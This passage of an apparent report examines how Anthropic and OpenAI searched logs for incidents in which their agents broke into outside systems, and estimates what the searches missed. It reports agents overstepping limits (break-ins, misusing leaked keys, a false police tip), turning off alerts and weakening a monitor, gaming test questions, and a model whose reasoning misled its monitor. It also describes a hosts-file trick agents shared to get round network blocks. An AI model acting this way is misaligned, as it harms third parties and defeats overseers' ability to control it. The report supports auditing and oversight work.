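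A careful search should therefore include two readings of each transcript, one with the reasoning and one without, and a flag from either should prompt a closer look. The second reading would be inexpensive protection against being misled by a persuasive transcript, costing at most another $736,000 for 9.2 million transcripts under the assumptions above, and somewhat less in practice because the reasoning is left out.

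Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests a further safeguard, which is to cut a transcript into pieces and ask a plain factual question about each. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original run's commands one at a time, without the surrounding context, and asked whether each came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to be real. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The same model could interpret the evidence well when it wasn't also reading 30 hours of its own justifications.

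The question probably also explains why Anthropic's searches found the Mythos 5 run when its offline monitor would not have. A monitor that has to decide whether conduct is permitted can be misled by arguments that it is, but it is harder to explain away a package on a real public website.

Anthropic tried two of its product safeguards on the same transcripts. One was the set of classifiers that block hacking requests to its released models. The other was the classifier that stops actions that look dangerous in Claude Code's auto mode, where Claude works without asking the user to approve each step.

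| Check | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Flagged, probably because the model wrote about the harm |
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Hacking classifiers, shown only the actions | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |

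The hacking classifiers look best here but would be the worst choice for searching hacking tests. When Anthropic gave them the whole transcript, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably on the test's own instructions. Many of the actions they flagged came before the model had reached the internet. They would presumably flag every honest run too, so the searcher would have as much to read as before. The auto-mode classifier has nearly the opposite weakness, because its instructions tell it to let intended hacking exercises proceed. Anthropic thinks it let most of the research model's attack through because the run looked so much like an intended exercise.

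Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitors, which stop a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly gets online, reliably catch these behaviours. It built the monitors in response to the incidents, so this was the least demanding of the tests.

### OpenAI's claim about its own monitors

OpenAI used a similar check to estimate that its expanded monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Many of its main training runs already had such a monitor, but the tests in which the incident happened did not. The company ran the monitors on the records afterwards, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes them as very effective at flagging the activity.

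OpenAI's result is credible for this incident because its agents often described exactly what they were doing. One wrote that they were attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token, "potentially outside intended scope", and another called the activity on the message board clearly unethical. Statements like these are very strong evidence for a monitor that reads the chain of thought. But Anthropic's monitor also reads the chain of thought, and it failed on a model whose written reasoning denied that anything real was happening. OpenAI's result is therefore weak evidence of how its monitors would perform on a model like Mythos 5.

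After the incident, OpenAI also adjusted the monitor it used to review old logs so that it would recognise more of the behaviour involved. This is sensible before searching for similar behaviour, but a fair test of the adjusted monitor would use incidents that the people tuning it had never seen.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the European think tank cep, Küsters argues that monitoring the chain of thought offers little practical protection, because detecting a problem in one transcript is different from raising a useful alarm across millions. The distinction is right, and it matters most for real-time monitoring. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in 10,000, it produces 100 false alarms for every million runs. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so each false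 alarm can interrupt somebody's work. People under this pressure may start finding reasons to dismiss alarms.

A retrospective audit can use a much more sensitive monitor than a security team on call at night could tolerate, because nobody has to respond within half an hour and a false alarm takes only reading time. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows that this approach can work at that scale, at least for incidents that leave an outside address in the record.

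### Having people confirm the findings

Even a very accurate model leaves people with many transcripts to check. If Claude had wrongly escalated one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts it reviewed, staff would have had 9,200 false alarms to check, some from runs lasting a day or more. It helps if the model identifies the exact actions that led it to escalate a transcript, so that a person can start there and compare them with the network logs and the test configuration.

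Human reviewers can also dismiss correct flags from automated monitors. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or ways to cheat. It later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed the monitors' flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for too long. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

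The same could easily happen in a log search, especially late in a long list of false alarms. Auditors should have to write down why they dismissed a flag, and a second person should read the serious ones without seeing the first person's verdict. If auditors dismissed flags because a test supposedly had no internet access, and somebody later discovers that it did, the written reasons let them find and reopen those flags.

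For its September analysis, Anthropic relied heavily on models to classify what Claude had written. Staff designed the classifiers and read flagged outputs, but could not check everything by hand. Anthropic therefore puts more trust in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. The jump from 1% to 50% when the reasoning was hidden from the monitor is good evidence that the reasoning had misled it, though the exact percentages deserve less weight.

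### What counts of common behaviour can add

Developers also search old logs to measure how often a behaviour occurs. OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and test runs this way after the Hugging Face attack. It found that in a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack, agents probed their surroundings beyond the limits of their task more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly the same, but the rate of more serious messages, such as those sharing data, rose sharply.

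Anthropic searched its training records for episodes in which a model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. The model was right that it was in a simulation. About 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes fit this description.

Anthropic could estimate that figure from a sample, because a behaviour that common will appear about ten times in 40,000 episodes. A random sample of that size would almost certainly miss all seven break-in runs among the 481 million transcripts, so finding such incidents requires running every transcript through at least the low-compute filter.

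Searchers can still use the counts to decide where to look first. The reckless episodes in Mythos 5's training were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had faults that made the intended solution unavailable. The real incidents also involved impossible or stalled tasks. Opus 4.6 had broken its own target, the internal research model could not reach its target, and the Opus 4.7 runs struggled with theirs before turning to a real company. OpenAI likewise found that its agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked.

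This suggests another filter that takes little compute: selecting runs that went on unusually long without success, or in which the target stopped responding. It doesn't require an outside address in the transcript or a correct belief about the sandbox. It would have selected the January run because of its eight failed attempts to give up.

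## OpenAI's review of past agent activity and the incidents found by outsiders

OpenAI's review of its old records has taken much longer than Anthropic's did. It began with one very serious break-in, and by late September OpenAI had contacted more than 100 other organisations as a result of the review, mostly about cases it considers minor. Meanwhile, outsiders without access to OpenAI's logs were finding traces of its agents on public websites. The best-documented case they found was one that people at OpenAI already knew about and had not disclosed.

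### How the month-by-month review works

The review grew out of the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI starts from the July incident and works backwards through its research and test runs one month at a time, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), which summarizes a page that the company keeps updating. By 5 September, OpenAI was notifying parties affected by its models "in less significant ways", according to a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* printed in full. The review does not appear to cover customers' use of released models.

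elbalad.news' *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها*, an Arabic article that draws on the *Guardian*, describes what OpenAI is looking for: cases in which a model reached or altered a website, or handled passwords, access keys and other credentials. This is a broader question than the one Anthropic asked in July, and it has to be, because many of OpenAI's agents had permission to be online.

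MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* lists the kinds of activity OpenAI has found so far:

- bypassing access controls, the barriers that keep visitors away from some of a site's pages or data;
- using login credentials or access keys that somebody had left exposed online;
- query or command injection, in which an agent enters text that the site's software then runs as an instruction;
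- reaching the internal workings of a running service that its users are not supposed to touch;
- "agent spam", OpenAI's name for posting on other people's sites in ways that may alter them and leave somebody to clean up.

The records come to about 50 petabytes. OpenAI calculates that a person reading nonstop at 240 words a minute would need about 66 million years to get through that much English text. AI systems pick out possible cases, and human investigators examine the evidence. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the company is using roughly 7,000 of Nvidia's recent AI chips for the review, at more than $500,000 a day. That is about $3 per chip per hour, so most of the cost is probably computing.

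Even with 7,000 chips, OpenAI can't have a model read all 50 petabytes closely. If all of it were text, at about four bytes per token, it would contain about 12.5 quadrillion tokens. Reading them at the illustrative price used earlier, $4 per million tokens, would cost $50 billion. Much of the data is probably screenshots, downloaded files and duplicate copies rather than text. Either way, OpenAI has to discard nearly all the data before a capable model reads the rest.

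OpenAI expects the review to take months, at a current cost of about $15 million a month. The pace so far suggests it will take that long. On 29 September, ten weeks after connecting its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI discovered that in June, the month before the break-in, they had accessed a New South Wales government website without authorisation, along with non-public historical data on bushfires. It told the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s reporting.

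Reviewing the most recent activity first is reasonable, because passwords that agents found in June are more likely to still work than ones they found in January, and newer models are generally more capable. But the organisations affected earliest will be the last to hear, and the oldest records are the most likely to disappear in the meantime. Anthropic's earliest case was the last one it found.

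### The number of notices and what they mean

On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified "dozens" of third parties. A week later the figure was more than 100, covering notices sent up to 26 September, one day after the first announcement. Either OpenAI sent a large batch at once or "dozens" loosely described a number already close to 100. The New South Wales notice came after 26 September, and OpenAI expects to send more.

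OpenAI sends notices not only for break-ins but also when it can't tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public, or when an agent's activity may have exposed a security weakness, so 100 notices do not mean 100 break-ins. Reuters quotes the company as saying that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". In those cases, an agent may have done something its developer now regrets without getting past any barrier.

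Mint reports that OpenAI judges most of the cases found so far to be low in severity, with little or no evidence of meaningful impact. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still describes the Hugging Face break-in as the most severe. Both judgements are plausible but provisional, and OpenAI is assessing its own models. Its published summaries don't name the affected organisations, so outsiders can check a case only if the organisation comes forward. The organisation may also know things that OpenAI can't learn from its logs, such as how sensitive a file was or how long somebody spent repairing a page.

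### What OpenAI found in its own records

The review found that agents in OpenAI's research environment had sent training and test data to outside services they were using. OpenAI says the vast majority of this data did not come from users, but by 25 September it had identified 53 instances in which agents had posted images provided by users to image-hosting sites. Mint reports that the images came from activity on ChatGPT.

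The links were unlisted, so anyone with the address could open an image, but visitors would not find it by browsing the host's public pages. OpenAI had worked with the hosts to remove most of the images and was still removing the rest. The hosts' access records could show whether anyone opened an image before it was removed.

OpenAI also disclosed on 25 September that its models had accessed public information on two US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and data from the US Census Bureau. In the SEC case, OpenAI found no use of credentials, no access to accounts or private information, and no changes to data or systems. MeriTalk cites newspaper reports that the departments of Commerce and Education were also affected. The Census Bureau is part of the Commerce Department, so the disclosure and the newspaper reports may partly describe the same events.

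OpenAI explains that models doing research often visit authoritative sources of public information, which governments and universities tend to run. This is plausible, since the agent that got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June was researching public spending on medicines. But it explains only why the agents visited these sites, not what they did after a site refused a request.

Another group of cases happened mostly inside OpenAI. In one, a model posted a researcher's GitHub token, a credential for the code-hosting service, in a public repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published six incidents in mid-September, the first under its new disclosure rules.

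OpenAI published another case on 20 October. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off alerts. OpenAI listed no outside party affected and said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. If agents could weaken a monitor, its past flags are an incomplete record of what they did, so anyone searching for past incidents has to check the underlying logs.

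### How outsiders found the German wiki

In late August, Sydney Von Arx, chief executive of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned researcher, were searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents. The Next Web reports that nobody had tipped them off. They found DSEwiki, the dormant German wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade and then thousands in a few weeks. They published their findings with Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen on 4 September.

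A wiki suits this kind of investigation because it normally keeps old versions of its pages, along with the time of each change and the editor's name or network address. A moderator had deleted many of the agents' pages, but according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history and published them. They also released their data, which Willison turned into a database anyone can search.

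The agents were doing timed tasks that required several rounds of web research. They used the wiki to pass answers and links to later groups of agents, and some tried to work out the random seeds behind the questions to predict the next questions. They also shared ways around their restrictions. One was to alter the hosts file, a machine's own list of network addresses, so that a blocked request looked like legitimate traffic to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. When the moderator started deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

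Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) adds that agents discussed impersonating the wiki's moderators and attacking the site with code that would run in its visitors' browsers. The tasks described in the posts fit a test of web research better than a test of hacking abilities, which is what Ars Technica thought the agents were probably taking. Unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, these agents were allowed to use the web, but OpenAI had meant to stop them from posting to it.

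### The number of posts

News reports differ on how many posts agents made on DSEwiki, a German wiki. The best figure is roughly 17,000. SiliconANGLE reports that the researchers counted about 18,000 agent posts in all, and that the rest were on other sites such as PublicTestWiki, Uncyclopedia and Texteditors.org. Ars Technica appears to have attributed the full total to DSEwiki. Reuters's figure of "more than 15,000" is consistent with 17,000.

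Around three-quarters of the edits came in a single week in June, after the moderator's first attempt to remove the agents' posts.

### The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's

The agents posted under more than 3,700 names, roughly half of which referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". These names are weak evidence that OpenAI ran the agents, since anyone can choose such a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure addresses, which is consistent with OpenAI but also with any other Azure customer.

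The visits from OpenAI's own network are much better evidence. On 21 June, the wiki began receiving visits from OpenAI addresses in San Francisco, in a pattern that looked human. The editing stopped the next day. Agents unconnected to OpenAI would have been unlikely to stop then. The researchers concluded that OpenAI employees had probably found the activity and shut it down.

OpenAI then settled the question on 5 September by referring to "our agents" in its public statement. Without that admission, the researchers' case would still have been strong, but it would have rested on matching dates and a visit to the site by someone in OpenAI's office.

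### OpenAI's answer about the wiki

OpenAI said it had regarded the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and as similar to cases it had already shared. It had historically treated misalignment as a research matter and published it in places such as the safety documents that accompany its models, while its security team handled break-ins. OpenAI conceded that its disclosure practices needed to expand and promised new rules, which it introduced later that month. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, it also objected to the word "hacking" and said it had not reviewed the report before publication.

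The objection to the word is fair, at least for most of what happened. Anyone could edit the site, and Satter and Seetharaman, who covered the story for Reuters, also describe the wider activity as closer in some ways to spam. But the comparison to spam describes the harm to the websites. Some of the messages contained instructions for escaping a sandbox, which is much more serious for whoever runs the sandbox.

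The claim of similarity is a less convincing reason for silence. Readers of OpenAI's safety documents could have learned that its models sometimes used the internet in unintended ways, but the wiki's moderator could not have used those documents to find out who was filling the site with pages, and the owners of other small wikis would not have known to check their own sites.

It is still unclear when OpenAI learned that its agents were using the wiki. OpenAI's statement did not give a date (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, which is narrower than denying that executives had. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki from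 OpenAI, but did not say when the report arrived, so OpenAI may have told a regulator before the public found out.

If the visitors on 21 June were OpenAI staff, someone at the company had seen agents coordinating on a public website almost three weeks before other agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Further sites

The report prompted volunteers such as Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, to start searching within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). By 9 September, Reuters had reviewed the work of six separate groups of investigators, who together had found more than ten further sites. Nolan (2026) gives the number as at least 12 in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit in California,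 counted 18 sites that the agents had used between May and July. These lists almost certainly overlap, so adding them would count some sites more than once.

The investigators used publicly visible records. The edit history of a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher showed nearly 30 edits from May to July in which agents left each other useful links. On text-sharing sites, where anyone can paste a note and share the link, they found more than 100 messages in which agents worked together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.

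Kenneth DeGraff, another researcher, found a less obvious trace at Vanderbilt University, which publishes statistics about traffic to its website. Agents had requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times. These requests left one user's access key and the agents' queries to an FBI crime-statistics service in a log that anyone could read. The agents had presumably put this text into the web addresses they requested, which such a log records in full.

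DeGraff concluded that the agents had collected access keys that people had carelessly left online, including one on an obscure GitHub page, and used them to pull data from the FBI service. The researchers cautioned that the service publishes crime figures and almost anyone can get a key, so the agents had evaded a limit on automated use but had not entered a private FBI database. The agents had still used other people's credentials without permission, which is one of the categories in OpenAI's review. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Nolan's request for comment.

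The evidence that these agents were OpenAI's is weaker than for the German wiki. It is mainly that the agents did similar tasks, behaved similarly and were active in the same few months. OpenAI admitted in a statement that its agents "wrote to several internet sites", but did not name the sites. A hoax is unlikely where a site's own records date the posts to May or June, because hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew about the behaviour then and could have imitated it. However, another developer's agents could have behaved similarly, so each site needs its own evidence.

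The dates also suggest that the behaviour continued after the editing stopped on DSEwiki. Byrd told Nolan that the new finds pointed to activity before and after the period covered in the original report. If the July posts came from the same agents, OpenAI had stopped them from using one message board but not others.

### Which cases OpenAI had missed

The public evidence divides the cases roughly as follows.

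| Case | Who found it | What OpenAI appears to have known |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales bushfire data | OpenAI | Missed from June until 29 September |
| SEC and Census Bureau sites | OpenAI | Probably missed until the review |
| Users' images on hosting sites | OpenAI | Probably missed until the review |
| DSEwiki | Outside researchers | Known for weeks, probably since June, and not disclosed |
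| Other wikis and text-sharing sites | Outside researchers | Unclear, though it knew of "several" sites by 5 September |
| FBI crime statistics | An outside researcher | Unclear |
| Weakened monitoring system | OpenAI | Unclear when anyone first noticed |

New South Wales is the only case in the table with a public date for when OpenAI discovered it. The other cases marked as missed have that label because OpenAI presented them as results of its review, but an employee could have seen one earlier without recognising it, as happened with the message board in May. OpenAI could remove most of this doubt, without identifying the affected organisations, by publishing when the activity in each case took place and when an employee first saw it.

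### What each kind of search can see

Outsiders find activity that left visible traces on public pages, so they are much better at finding agents that write than agents that only read. An agent that copies a restricted file may leave a trace only in the server's private log, so nobody browsing the web would have discovered the bushfire data incident. The unlisted images would have been nearly as hard to find, and the weakened monitor would have been impossible to find. Outsiders are also more likely to notice agents on quiet sites. Thousands of edits stand out on a wiki that normally gets two a year, but might look like normal activity on a busy site.

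If OpenAI kept the records, it can search for all of these, read an agent's reasoning, find failed attempts and trace one run across many websites. An investigator on the open web sees a message posted under an invented name and has to guess what task produced it.

But OpenAI's search depends on what the company counts as an incident. OpenAI had records of the wiki activity and staff who knew about it, but it didn't pursue the case for months because it had classed the activity as research. The outsiders had no such category, and they could also see the moderator's side, including the deletions and the agents' attempts to get around them, which an agent's transcript might record only in part. Because they published the pages, readers can check their account against the posts.

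Outsiders don't need to know in advance which developer to investigate. A search of wikis and text-sharing sites would also find agents running on an open model, even if no company has logs of their activity.

The two searches would be more useful together. OpenAI could give trusted investigators the names that agents used or phrases that recur in their messages, and the investigators could search for these on sites that OpenAI's filter had missed. The investigators could give OpenAI their list of sites to match against its records. OpenAI would then learn which of those sites its review had already found, and that overlap could help estimate how many incidents neither search has found.

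## Estimating how many incidents a search missed

On 9 September, Anthropic reported that its search of 481 million transcripts had found four break-ins and nothing else as severe. Later that month it discovered more cases, according to a White House statement quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. The police say Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

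Anthropic rates the new cases as much less severe than the break-ins, but an outsider can't tell why they weren't among the earlier search's findings. The search may not have covered those transcripts, the filter may have discarded them, Claude may have reviewed them and flagged nothing, or staff may have set them aside as too mild. The first three explanations would also raise doubts about how many serious incidents the search could have missed.

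A search that finds no further incidents is good evidence that there were none only if it was likely to find them. Developers often word such findings carefully. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) refers to the cases "identified to date". After an initial scan of its own tests, METR wrote in *Update on Security at METR* (2026) that it "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This wording is honest, but readers can't tell from it how likely the scan was to find such an incident.

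### Recall and false alarms

Recall is the share of the real incidents in a set of logs that a search finds. If the logs contain 20 incidents and the search finds 15, its recall is 75%. The people running the search know that they found 15 but not that there were 20, so they have to estimate recall indirectly.

A search can usually raise its recall by flagging more transcripts, but then people have more false alarms to check. In this invented example, a million transcripts contain 20 incidents:

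| Setting | Incidents found | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 40% | 100 |
| Medium | 15 | 75% | 2,000 |
| Loose | 19 | 95% | 50,000 |

Recall also falls at every step. Suppose the list of logs includes 90% of the incidents, the filter keeps 90% of those, the model flags 90% of what it reads, and people confirm 90% of the real incidents it flags. The whole search then finds about 66% of the incidents, but a developer that tests only the model would report 90%.

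### What record review found in hospitals

Hospitals have the same problem with patients harmed by their treatment. For years, most US hospitals relied mainly on staff to report such harm. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) tested how much harm that approach missed.

The researchers randomly selected 795 adult patients from October 2004 at three large US teaching hospitals and compared three methods on them. The first was each hospital's voluntary reporting system. The second was the Patient Safety Indicators, a federal agency's automated check of the diagnosis codes that hospitals record at discharge. The third was the Global Trigger Tool, in which trained reviewers look through a patient's chart for clues, such as an abnormal laboratory result or the use of an antidote. When they find one, they investigate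 whether treatment harmed the patient. Four non-physician reviewers did the first reading, and two physicians did the second.

The three methods found 393 harmful events in total. About a third of the patients had suffered at least one.

| Method | Events found | Share of the 393 | Recall at one hospital | Specificity at that hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 90.1% | 94.9% | 100% |
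| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 8.9% | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Voluntary reporting | 4 | 1.0% | 0% | 100% |

The last two columns count patients rather than events. They come from a separate check at one of the hospitals, where a physician-led team reviewed all of each patient's records, including those from outside that hospital stay. Recall is the share of harmed patients that a method identified, and specificity is the share of unharmed patients that it did not flag. Staff at that hospital had reported none of the harmed patients in the sample. In the same check, a more detailed automated screen of diagnosis codes had a recall of 46.6% but a specificity of only 90.1%.

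The full review was used as the ground truth, but it also relied on written records. Neither the review nor the Global Trigger Tool could detect harm that nobody wrote down, so 94.9% is recall for documented harm. Classen and colleagues expect the true rate of harm to be higher, because researchers who watch care directly find more of it.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to voluntary reporting, because the study counted harm whether or not anyone could have prevented it, and 58% of the events were at the mildest level, temporary harm that required treatment. But staff had reported only two of the 33 events at the three most severe levels.

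The overlap between the methods is harder to interpret because their counts add up to exactly 393, as if no two methods had found the same event. Perhaps the study credited each event to only one method. If it didn't, the Global Trigger Tool missed four of the eight events that ended in death, and the Patient Safety Indicators found those four.

The three hospitals had unusually strong safety programmes, so other hospitals may have different rates. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the Global Trigger Tool, partly funded the study, and all of its authors had ties to the institute. This makes other evidence about the tool useful. *Performance characteristics of a methodology to quantify adverse events over time* (Sharek, Parry and Goldmann, 2011) found satisfactory agreement between hospitals' own reviewers and external reviewers who used the tool. However, two reviewers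 can miss the same event, so their agreement doesn't measure recall.

The result is still good evidence that reading records finds far more incidents than waiting for reports. It fits what happened in July, when no victim had reported Claude's break-ins to Anthropic. But its numbers don't apply to AI logs, because incidents there are much rarer. The known break-ins account for about one in 69 million of the transcripts in Anthropic's second search. Even a screen with the 98.5% specificity of the Patient Safety Indicators would raise about 7 million false alarms in a search that size. Recall is also much harder to estimate from a random sample when incidents are this rare.

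### Checking a random sample

The most direct way to estimate what a search missed is to read some of what it discarded. In Anthropic's second search, the filter did not flag 471.8 million transcripts. Suppose staff read a random sample of 3,000 of them and find no incidents.

Let p be the share of unflagged transcripts that contain an incident. The chance that one random transcript is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all 3,000 are clean is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

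(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

When a large random sample contains no incidents, the upper bound on the incident rate is about three divided by the sample size. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A rate of 0.1% across 471.8 million transcripts would mean about 472,000 missed incidents. The check can't rule out that many, but it isn't evidence that the search missed that many. If there were 1,000 incidents among the unflagged transcripts, a random sample of 3,000 would still contain none of them more than 99% of the time.

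Reading more transcripts improves the estimate only slowly. To rule out ten or more missed incidents with the same confidence, Anthropic would have to read about 122 million of the unflagged transcripts. At the illustrative price of 8 cents each, that would cost nearly $10 million.

Concentrating on risky runs is much cheaper. Suppose 200,000 of the unflagged transcripts come from hacking tests without the usual safeguards. If reviewers read a sample of 3,000 from this group and found no incidents, the upper bound for the group would be about 200 incidents. If they read 60,000 and found none, the upper bound would be eight. If these long transcripts cost $4 each to read, the larger sample would cost $240,000.

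All seven known break-in runs were hacking tests built by the same partner, so it makes sense to read mostly logs from such tests. But the result applies only to the group the developer sampled. The false police tip came from a test unrelated to hacking, which is a good reason to keep checking a smaller sample of everything else.

These bounds also assume that the reader recognises every incident in the sample. If the reader recognises only half of them, the upper bound roughly doubles. A model that repeats the search with the same instructions will probably repeat its mistakes, so people or a different model need to check the sample.

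### Planting known incidents

A developer can also hide known incidents in the logs and count how many the search finds. Suppose it plants 30 and the search finds them all. If recall is r, the chance of finding all 30 is r³⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 90.5%. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that recall is above 90%. If the search found only 27 of the 30, the lower bound would drop to about 76%.

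The result holds only for incidents like the planted ones. Thirty variations on the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published would show little about whether the search would find an agent that quietly uses someone else's access key. The developer should vary the planted cases in ways likely to matter: whether an outside address appears, whether the model insists that everything is simulated, and whether a subagent carries out the attack. But if it plants three examples each of ten kinds, finding all three of one kind shows only that recall for that kind is above about 37%.

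Anthropic ran a very small test of this sort when it tried its offline monitor on three of the known incidents. The monitor would have caught two of them, which is consistent with recall as low as 14%.

Anthropic can make many more test cases. To study the break-ins, it built a simulated hacking test with no solution inside the permitted scope and ran Mythos 5 on it 150 times. The model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious file or breaking into another party's system, in 82% of runs, which produced about 123 harmful transcripts. Claude Opus 5 took such actions in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the released models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did attack in 38% of runs.

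These transcripts would be useful for testing a search, though they differ somewhat from real incidents. An automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour, and some of the simulated messages read as though a language model had written them. A reviewing model might therefore flag or dismiss a transcript because it looks artificial rather than because of how the AI behaved.

It also matters where the developer plants the cases. If it adds them after assembling the list of logs, they can't show whether the list is complete, which was the problem with Anthropic's July search. To test that step, a developer could stage a break-in inside a partner's test environment, against a server the developer owns, and see whether the transcript reaches the people running the search, who shouldn't know about the test in advance.

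### Comparing two independent searches

Another method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count in full. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later check how many animals in a second catch are marked. The method works for incidents if two teams search the same logs independently.

Suppose that one team finds 24 incidents and the other finds 15, with 9 in common. The first team found 9 of the second team's 15, so its recall appears to be 60%. If 24 incidents are 60% of the total, the total is 40:

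24 × 15 / 9 = 40.

Together the teams found 24 + 15 − 9 = 30 different incidents, so the estimate is that both missed about ten. The simple formula tends to be too high when the numbers are small, and it breaks down if the teams have no incidents in common. A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman adjusts for this:

(24 + 1) × (15 + 1) / (9 + 1) − 1 = 39.

Either figure is rough. With counts this small, the plausible range runs from the 30 incidents already found to about 50.

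The method assumes that an incident found by one search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Real searches often break this assumption, because some incidents are easier for any search to find. Suppose there are 60 incidents, half of them obvious and half obscure, and each team finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each team would find about 27 incidents, with 19 or 20 in common. The formula would estimate a total of about 37, which suggests that the teams missed only two or three incidents, when they actually missed about 25. If neither search could find any of the obscure incidents, the estimate would be the same however many of them there were.

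Two teams that use the same model and the same filter are therefore a poor pair to compare. A developer searching its own logs and outsiders searching public websites are a better pair because they rely on different records. But if outsiders mostly find agents that write on public pages and the developer mostly finds agents that read restricted data, they will have few cases in common, and the formula will overestimate the total instead of underestimating it.

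Someone also has to decide which findings describe the same incident. The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* says that the research lab Transluce detected a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumed to be OpenAI's. The researchers can't tell whether to count this attack once or twice unless OpenAI tells them whether its own review also found it.

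### What Anthropic's searches can rule out

Anthropic's July search found three of the four break-ins now known. That is a recall of 75% among known break-ins, and counting any that nobody has found would lower the figure. Four cases are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a fair sample of all the break-ins, finding three would be consistent with recall as low as 25%.

The second search found all four, but Anthropic already knew about them when it designed that search. All four involved unexpected internet access in environments from the same partner, and the filter looked for internet access. Finding them again confirms that the search works on cases like these, but it is weak evidence about how well the search finds other kinds. Even if they had been planted cases, finding all four would show only that recall was above about 47%.

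The capture-recapture estimate is even more misleading. The first search found three incidents and the second found four, including the same three, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, with none missed. The formula assumes that the two searches were independent, but the second started with the incidents the first had found.

The stronger evidence is that the second search covered hundreds of millions of additional transcripts and found no fifth break-in. If its recall is r, the chance that it would miss every one of k further break-ins is (1 − r)ᵏ. The table gives the largest number that it would still have at least a 5% chance of missing entirely:

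| Recall for such break-ins | Further break-ins it could plausibly have missed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 25% | 10 |
| 10% | 28 |

If the logs Anthropic searched had contained dozens more break-ins like the known four, even a mediocre search would probably have found at least one of them. The number missed is therefore probably small, and may well be zero. But this calculation assumes that the search had some chance of finding each break-in. It sets no limit on the number of incidents that leave no outside address in the transcript, because the filter would discard all of them.

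### The figures a real estimate needs

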